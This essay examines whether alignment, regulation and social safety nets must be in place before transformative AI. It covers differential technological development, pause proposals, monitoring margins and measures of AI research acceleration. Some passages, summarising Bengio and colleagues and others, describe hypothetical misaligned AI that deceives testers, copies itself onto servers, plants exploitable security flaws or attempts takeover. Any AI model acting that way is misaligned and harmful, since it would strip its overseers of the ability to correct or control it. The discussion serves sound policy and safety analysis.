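# Can alignment, regulation and social safety nets be ready before transformative AI, and must they come first?

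## What would it mean for safeguards to be ready before transformative AI?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now release a more capable model every few months. Legislatures usually need several years to pass a major law on a new technology, and countries have built their welfare systems over decades. Germany, for example, introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883 but national unemployment insurance only in 1927. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei notes that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can spend that long on a single act. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and has a stake in how people see the pace of AI, but the mismatch is evident without his example.

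Many people conclude that society should put safeguards in place first, and should slow AI down if the safeguards are late. The safeguards they mean are alignment, regulation and social safety nets. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Social safety nets are public programmes that replace or support income when people cannot earn it. The sequencing claim is that given safeguards must be working before given AI capabilities exist or come into use. Testing this claim requires defining "transformative AI", "ready" and "before", and "before" is at least as difficult to define as the other two.

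### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

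- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size;
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human employees, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

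Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. The difference matters for timing because the rough version concerns what has happened to the world, while most of the detailed version concerns what systems can do. A model could pass the jobs test on the day its developer finishes training it, years before firms and governments have reorganised around it. The Alignment Forum entry *Transformative AI* uses the rough version as its definition and distinguishes the term from superintelligence, which refers to abilities rather than effects on the world.

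Later writers kept the emphasis on effects. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) object that older terms such as "artificial general intelligence" focus concern mostly on systems that resemble human minds. They point to Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who in 1965 imagined machines that could take over any human function in an organisation and discussed this in purely economic terms. Open Philanthropy later issued a note to stress that it had in mind a larger change than people often mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

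Superintelligence, a narrower idea than transformative AI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) picture cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including research, and economic growth that speeds up perhaps by several orders of magnitude. A superintelligence would very probably be transformative, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent. Karnofsky's examples include a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and is otherwise unremarkable. So a safety net could be badly needed long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

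Having safeguards ready "before" transformative AI is a hard standard to apply, because the start of the transformation may be clear only in hindsight. Nobody living through the industrial revolution could have named its start date, and historians had to date it later by its effects. If AI transforms work gradually, it may reach programmers many years before nurses, and at each point officials can reasonably say that the transformation has not begun, until it is too late to prepare. Amodei describes the early part of this from experience. Policymakers who looked only at what AI could do a few years ago saw something like the latest consumer app, and he grants that even willing ones would have struggled to design good rules for effects nobody had yet seen.

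### Existence, internal use and diffusion

A deadline is more useful when it refers to something people can observe. Suppose a developer trains a model that can do most of an accountant's work. The capability exists once training finishes, even if nobody has discovered it yet. The developer then uses the model internally, on its own books, code and research. Diffusion comes last, as accounting firms buy the model, change how they work and hire fewer people. Internal use may begin within weeks of the end of training, but diffusion may come years later.

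Different dangers begin at different points on that path. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. Once a developer uses the model for research, it can speed up work on its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Large job losses come only after AI spreads through the economy. A safety net that starts paying in the year accounting firms begin layoffs is on time, but an alignment method that arrives that year may come after the developer has already trusted the model with its internal systems.

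The distinction also exposes a difficulty with some proposed laws. Amodei wants governments to treat the most capable models as they treat aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block a release. An aeroplane endangers few people until it carries passengers, so testing it just before then is early enough. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and Amodei says models already write most of these companies' code. The power to block a release does nothing about the months a model has already spent in use inside the company. Amodei's list of risks to test for includes automated research that could accelerate the others, which suggests that he sees the problem.

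### What readiness requires

Alignment is ready when developers can show, with high confidence, that a system of a given ability is safe. Methods that align a coding assistant may fail on a system that plans over months or notices when someone is testing it, so the work is never permanently finished. "High confidence" also needs a number, which few writers give. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests counting the problem as solved when the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) from the arrival of superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, so meeting his standard would have required a five-hundredfold reduction.

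Testing alone could not confirm such a figure. To be 95% confident that an ordinary fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without seeing it. Superintelligence arrives once, so developers could only rehearse its arrival, and those rehearsals lose their value if the system behaves differently when it recognises them. A developer would therefore have to explain why the system behaves well, and a clean test record could only support that explanation.

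Regulation is ready when an authority has the legal power, the staff and the measurements to act. An agency needs its own engineers to check a company's claims about what a model can do, and it needs the power to block the model if it is to do more than report its concerns. The American state laws that Anthropic supported in 2025, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. This transparency supplies some of the measurements, but Amodei himself now argues that it is not enough, and asks for outside testing and a government power to stop deployment.

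Safeguards can pass this test without a complete rulebook, and a rulebook written in advance may focus on the wrong risks. Amodei reports that when Anthropic wrote rigid lists of safety requirements for its future models, minor items were likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its list in a week, and an authority with broad powers and good measurements could also adjust, but a detailed statute written years ahead could not.

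A safety net is ready when income support starts quickly and at the scale of the loss. Existing programmes can fall far short of that. Suppose a wave of automation puts people out of work for a full year. If unemployment insurance reaches a third of them, replaces half their pay and runs out after six months, it covers about 8% of the wages they lose that year (a third of a half of a half). Readiness also depends on how long the loss lasts, because a country well prepared for temporary losses may have no support in place for permanent ones. Amodei separates measures that slow or soften displacement, such as wage insurance (which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job), from the long-term income support that would be needed if demand for labour fell permanently.

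### Differential technological development

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive is older than current AI, and biology gives a simple example. Scientists can quickly adapt a vaccine platform, a general method for producing vaccines, to a new germ. Suppose there were also a tool that let a small group with little skill design a dangerous pathogen. Perhaps both will exist eventually, but the order in which they arrive determines how long the world is exposed. Scientists could respond to an attack within months if the platform came first, but if the design tool came first, many people could attack for years before anyone could respond.

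The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has something like a test of readiness. According to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*, it requires applicants to plan laboratory studies against three different pathogens and an early human trial for at least one vaccine target. It encourages them to practise on known pathogens so that their vaccine platforms will work on unknown ones. Such preparation is slow. The mRNA vaccines of the COVID-19 pandemic rested on decades of earlier research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

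The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable. He argued that people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. They should therefore slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. This sequence allows a period in which a few responsible actors have the weapons.

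Although Bostrom is known for his warnings about AI, he wanted superintelligence to arrive early, ahead of nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps that preference under the heading "preferred order of arrival". In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) replies that superintelligence might make matters worse by helping attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective.

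Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* records Bostrom's view that safety is the part of AI where faster progress most clearly reduces existential risk. He thought that if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, the result would be substantially good even if faster AI were itself harmful, because the safety field was so much smaller.

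Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a tool for ordinary innovation policy. They model it on climate policy, in which governments promote low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. They recommend advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. In the biological example, these might be the vaccine platform, DNA-synthesis machines that refuse dangerous orders, and research methods that yield the same knowledge without creating a dangerous germ. The approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are "sometimes viable". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changes the name but keeps these conditions.

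The claim that safeguards should come before transformative AI needs a broad definition of "technology", because laws and income support are not technologies in the everyday sense. In a forum post, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in a definition that includes "institution design principles", and mention that they nearly called differential technology development "responsible innovation sequencing".

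The principle is easy to accept but hard to apply. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) found the principle hard to disagree with but complained that the book gives little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down. Nielsen shows that it can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive but could make a first strike more tempting. A vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it for his own side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too soon, and compares them to locks, which people still fit even though they do not stop a determined burglar.

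### Will they be ready, and must they come first?

Forecasting whether the safeguards will be ready is separate from judging whether they must come first, which is a question about what to do if they are not ready. McAleese observes that most earlier work only made forecasts, as if superintelligence's arrival date were fixed, and neglected to ask which date would be best.

People on both sides use predictions about whether safeguards will be ready to settle whether they must come first. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's book, argues that it is rational to assume humanity will solve the problem of unfriendly superintelligence, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. This argument against delay depends on a forecast, and it fails if the forecast is too optimistic. To conclude instead that AI must wait because the safeguards will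 be late, one must also show that proceeding without them would be worse than the delay.

The forecast and the judgement also interact, because people prepare for a technology partly because they see it approaching. Betz (2017) sets out the reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments. Society prepares seriously only once it takes the prospect seriously, which happens only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early starts from a lower base, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare. On this argument, holding back the research could also postpone the preparation.

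The claim that safeguards must come first has weaker and stronger forms. In the weak form, governments, funders and companies should speed up the safeguards, but nobody has to hold back AI. Bostrom's remark about the 100 extra safety researchers supports this form. Few people have reason to object to it, unless the money is wasted or the safety work makes AI more capable.

A middle form ties a particular safeguard to a particular capability or use. A company might have to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until outside testers had found its protections adequate. Amodei's proposal is of this kind. It covers four named risks, and he does not yet propose legislation for the stage at which AI might resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Companies may not put safeguards first voluntarily because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, a race makes developers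 less willing to accept delays while they install and test methods of control. The argument is then about where to set each capability threshold and who enforces it.

In its strong form, the claim is that nobody should build transformative AI until alignment, regulation and safety nets are all working. Its nearest precedent is a thought experiment in Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Self-replicating weapons will be much easier to make than a defence against them, other laboratories will soon catch up, and a single release could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that until reliable countermeasures are in place, states must stop the machine from spreading, by force if persuasion fails. Even in this scenario, he wanted temporary limits on the machine's uses, with thorough monitoring, and did not insist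 on a ban.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one failure would be final. This may be roughly true of a misaligned superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for late income support, which would cause great hardship but could still be corrected the following year. Anyone who holds the strong form therefore needs a separate argument for each safeguard, because the case for putting alignment first does not show that regulation and social safety nets must also come first.

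## Why might safeguards have to come first?

The argument for putting safeguards first has four premises and a conclusion. Each premise leaves a question for its supporters to answer.

1. AI capabilities advance faster than safeguards. How much time is there, and can alignment research, regulation and social safety nets be ready within it?
2. Nobody can undo some of the harms that AI might cause. Which harms are these, and so which safeguards should precede which capabilities?
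3. For those harms, learning from failure comes too late. Can researchers learn enough beforehand, or does safety research need the dangerous systems to exist first?
4. Society can change the order at an acceptable cost. How long is it worth waiting, and would competing companies and countries keep to the order?
5. So the safeguards must come first.

The argument for putting safeguards first depends on harms that destroy people's ability to correct the mistake, not just harms that nobody can undo. Nobody can undo a death, yet aviation became very safe by learning from fatal crashes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three harms that would destroy this ability: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

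### Lagging research and weak institutions

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper in *Science*, that society was already behind schedule. Companies were tripling their spending on training the leading models every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased the effective computing power behind the leading models roughly tenfold each year. Meanwhile, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

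More computing power makes models more capable, but Bengio and colleagues do not expect it to make them safe. A more capable model can better exploit weaknesses in testing and supervision, for example by giving answers that are false but convincing. Larger models are also harder to interpret. Safety therefore needs its own research, and they admit they do not know whether it can succeed in time. They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

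The share of publications measures effort, but it is a weak guide to how fast a field progresses, which also depends on how hard its problems are. The argument about computing power is better evidence for a lag, because it gives a reason why the money that improves capabilities would not improve safety at the same rate.

Bengio and colleagues found government institutions similarly unprepared. Many of the early rules were voluntary, applied in few countries, and left out military systems and systems still in development. They proposed requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a given capability milestone and relax if progress slows. They also argued that governments should be able to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections are ready. Their proposal is the middle form of the sequencing claim. One attraction is that legislators who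 disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

They also held that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. That is a good reason to start preparing, but a weaker reason to delay AI. A government that trains inspectors two years early wastes two years of salaries. If it delays AI by two years, it also gives up whatever good the technology would have done in that time.

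Bengio and colleagues apply the word "irreversibly" most clearly to loss of control. A system with goals its developers did not intend might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto servers around the world. It might also plant security flaws in the software it writes and exploit them later. But people could lose control even if no system did any of this. If AI decisions are faster and cheaper than human ones, a company that keeps paying staff to check them may lose business to a rival that does not. Armies and governments face similar pressure.

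### Only one try

Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to superintelligence development, argue that this method fails for a system able to overpower its makers. Adler's review of the book quotes the central passage, which describes a gap between "before" and "after" in AI development. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so engineers can survive failed tests. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers have to do all their testing before the gap, but their methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

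Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could solve alignment with enough attempts, as people solved flight. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but they object to building it before anyone knows how to direct its goals.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the Viking 1 lander. NASA designed this Mars probe so that engineers could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the mistake. Similarly, if a company plans to monitor a superintelligence and switch it off at the first sign of trouble, the monitoring and the switch have to work the first time. Adler makes this point too, but he is torn because he feels that such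 schemes ought to add some robustness.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker AI but doubts that they can learn enough. By analogy, repaying a ten-dollar loan is little evidence that someone can be trusted with a billion dollars, because they can tell that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

Other researchers expect people to learn more from early failures, and a commenter on the essay quotes several of them. Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith thinks developers might catch systems attempting to take over. These views are all consistent with the claim that there is a first critical try. Another commenter observes that the disagreement is about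 how much of the earlier learning would still apply, and the essay's historical examples cannot settle that. The same uncertainty affects the common reply that developers make AI safe by deploying it and fixing what goes wrong.

Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War and that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had no second attempt, but as one commenter points out, Germany was also relying on a single attempt, and its plan worked. To conclude that everyone dies, Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises about how hard alignment is and what a misaligned system could do. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, both questions are open, as is the question of what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

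Caution can be justified despite this uncertainty. Adler is not sure the book is right, but thinks it would be outlandish to tolerate even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying if people could do anything about it. However, the argument applies only to a system that could defeat every attempt to correct it. AI that transformed office work but remained easy to switch off would also be transformative, but people would have many tries at managing it.

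### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The letter argued that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that larger potential effects called for greater confidence. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale.

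The letter covered all three safeguards. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would work on new regulators, auditing and liability rules, and institutions able to cope with the economic disruption AI would cause.

But a pause of fixed length doesn't suit a demand for confidence, because it can end before anyone is confident. The laboratories did not pause. If they had, six months might have been enough to draft a protocol, but it would have been very little time to establish a regulator, let alone reform a welfare system.

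In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text with conditions in place of a period. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should stay in force at least until both of these exist:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

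The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, cited polling in which about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. The Center also reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised the statement for lacking detail on how to implement a prohibition. The writer Scott Alexander replied that public agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details.

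This is the strong form of the sequencing claim, but it applies only to superintelligence. A company could build AI that did most office work without breaching the prohibition. The conditions for lifting it also leave out much of what the 2023 signatories wanted. The statement's introduction mentions the danger of people becoming economically obsolete, yet both conditions could be met in a country with no new income support if the public was willing to go ahead. Voters who feared for their jobs might withhold their consent until they had a safety net, but the statement doesn't require one.

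### When is a slow response good enough?

Advocates of putting safeguards first usually begin with the difference in speed. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to see how much follows from it. They compare two lengths of time. One is the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use (τ_capability), and the other is the time that people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place (τ_response). The response is slow when

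τ_capability < τ_response

They also define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G = C_AI − C_control

The gap between capability (C_AI) and control (C_control) widens when capability grows faster. Control is inadequate when the gap reaches some critical level. A slow response doesn't prove that either has happened, because the two intervals don't measure how large each change is or how much spare protection existed at the start. Existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, or the developer may hold a model back until the response is ready.

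Suppose a company monitors its AI agents for dangerous behaviour, and its engineers can measure the agents' abilities and the strength of the monitoring in the same units. New versions of the agents arrive in months 1, 4 and 7, and every three months after that. Each adds 5 points of ability. The monitoring team takes nine months to respond, and each response adds 15 points of protection. The response takes three times as long as the interval between versions, but each side gains 15 points every nine months, so the gap does not widen from one cycle to the next. Whether the monitoring is good enough depends on how much spare protection the company had to begin with:

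| Month | Event | Spare protection, large initial margin | Spare protection, small initial margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | New version | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | New version | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | New version | 25 | −5 |
| 9 | Monitoring team responds | 40 | 10 |

The slow response is always enough with the large margin, but with the small one, the monitoring is inadequate from month 7 to month 9 and for two months in every later cycle.

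A widening gap may not be dangerous for a long time. If each response added only 12 points, a company that started with 40 points to spare would lose 3 points of that margin per cycle, but its monitoring would not fall short until month 88, more than seven years later. But a company whose monitoring is already inadequate stays in danger even if the gap stops growing.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a real scale like this one. They add that a single score could hide a serious weakness, since good protection against one danger does not make up for poor protection against another. People can also misjudge their margin. French commanders in 1940 knew they would need time to move troops to the Ardennes forest. According to Yudkowsky, they expected the Germans to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would have given them enough time. The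 Germans got through too quickly for the French plan to work.

A difference in speed is therefore not enough to show that safeguards must come first. The argument depends on the stronger claim that a dangerous capability will arrive before the safeguards against it are adequate. Where that is true, a short delay may be enough to restore the order. The company with the small margin could hold back the version due in month 7 until the monitoring team responds in month 9. This would delay one version in three by two months, and the company's protection would never fall short. If the response took ten years, the same rule would require a far longer delay.

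### Loss of control and job loss

How serious those two months of inadequate monitoring are depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. Suppose each shortfall carries an independent 2% chance of a serious failure. With 13 shortfalls in ten years, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 23% (1 − 0.98¹³). People would suffer a loss from a recoverable failure, but they could then improve the monitoring and reduce the risk of another, which they would have no chance to do after a permanent loss of control.

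Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) want an international halt that could last for decades, so they have no motive to play down AI's dangers. Yet in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they judge that humanity can probably survive economies destabilised by rapid automation, along with wars, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They use "irreversible" only for AI that becomes capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. They think a halt would also help with mass unemployment, but their main reasons for wanting one are misalignment and AI takeover.

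A government can respond late to ordinary job loss and still do much good, because it remains able to help. If a worker loses $4,000 a month and support arrives ten months late, the government can still pay the missing $40,000. In March 2020, after the pandemic had begun to close businesses, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and allowed many self-employed people to claim for weeks already past. Many of them waited a long time for the money, and back pay does not return a home a family has already lost or restore a career.

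This difference would shrink if AI took away people's means of obtaining help as well as their wages, for example because workers lost their bargaining power once they were no longer needed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could become permanently disempowered by gradually handing over decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. They do not treat delegation alone as proof of this outcome, since people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. Anyone who argues that safety nets must come before transformative AI because the harm would be irreversible would have to show that late support leads to this kind of loss. Otherwise, the reason to prepare early is to prevent hardship, which is a strong reason to build safety nets now but a much weaker reason to stop AI until they are finished.

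Whether regulation must come first depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If a legislature is late to regulate AI hiring tools, courts can still compensate some people whom employers wrongly rejected. But a power to halt the training of a dangerous system is useless if regulators get it after the system has escaped control.

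## How much time is there?

The deadline for giving governments the power to halt training depends on how fast AI companies improve their models, while the deadline for income support depends on diffusion, the spread of those models into everyday use. By late 2026, models were improving very fast, and perhaps at an increasing pace, but their effect on the wider economy was still hard to see in the statistics.

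### How fast are models improving?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, five points would take about four months. The index is useful for comparing rates of progress, but nobody can tell from a score of 174 whether a model could do an accountant's job.

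METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents (models that can use a computer and act over many steps) then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which one can write as

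p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about five minutes. This last figure is an extrapolation, because METR has too few tasks to measure very high reliability well, but it helps to explain why a company might give a model a day's work and still check all of it.

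A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. The person METR uses for comparison is new to the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 12 hours of any office job.

The length of the tasks AI can complete, known as its time horizon, is growing quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, which means the horizon doubled every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so in November 2026 it published results on a harder set in *AI R&D-relevant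 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

Individual horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The doubling time is more reliable, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If horizons double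 every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by about five months, which matters little to a government deciding whether to prepare for 2028 or 2048.

A bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it would distort the doubling time itself. Such a bias would arise if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the continued growth beyond 30 minutes more impressive.

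The larger doubt is whether progress on tasks a computer can check carries over to other work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and is easiest when a computer can recognise it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

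In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. He finds that at 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That is a large gap in usefulness, but a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so performance on real work would be 20 months behind if it improved as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam's more important finding is that performance on real work improved more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026, so the lag is growing. Four months at one company is a short record for predicting how long the lag will become.

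### How AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement starts well before any system builds its successor alone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps:

1. A more capable model does more research work, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. This work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
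3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop begins again.

Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI makes the next one quicker to find. If the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one of the same size takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. In theory, an endless series would fit into four years, although some physical limit would intervene. But if good ideas run out faster than AI gets better at finding them, each improvement might take 10% longer than the last, and progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only keep the present trend going.

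Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 mostly concern the first step. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

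In a more controlled test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best version of Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But people set the goal and the scoring method in advance, and much of research is deciding what to try.

Anthropic also tested this by asking models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best one from April 2026. The increase suggests that the models' judgement was improving, but the results aren't evidence that the models have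 better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

At OpenAI, agents now do a great deal of work under supervision. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

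*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports new figures that the company published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the whole loop. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR did not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

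Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the training methods use it, so the two growth rates add up:

g(capability) = g(methods) + g(computing power)

Suppose computing power and better methods each contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. To reach 4 with no extra growth in computing power, methods must improve three times as fast and contribute 3. Improving methods requires both labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K). If these matter equally, research speed is proportional to √(L × K), so tripling it with the same K requires nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because researchers have already found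 the easier improvements, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

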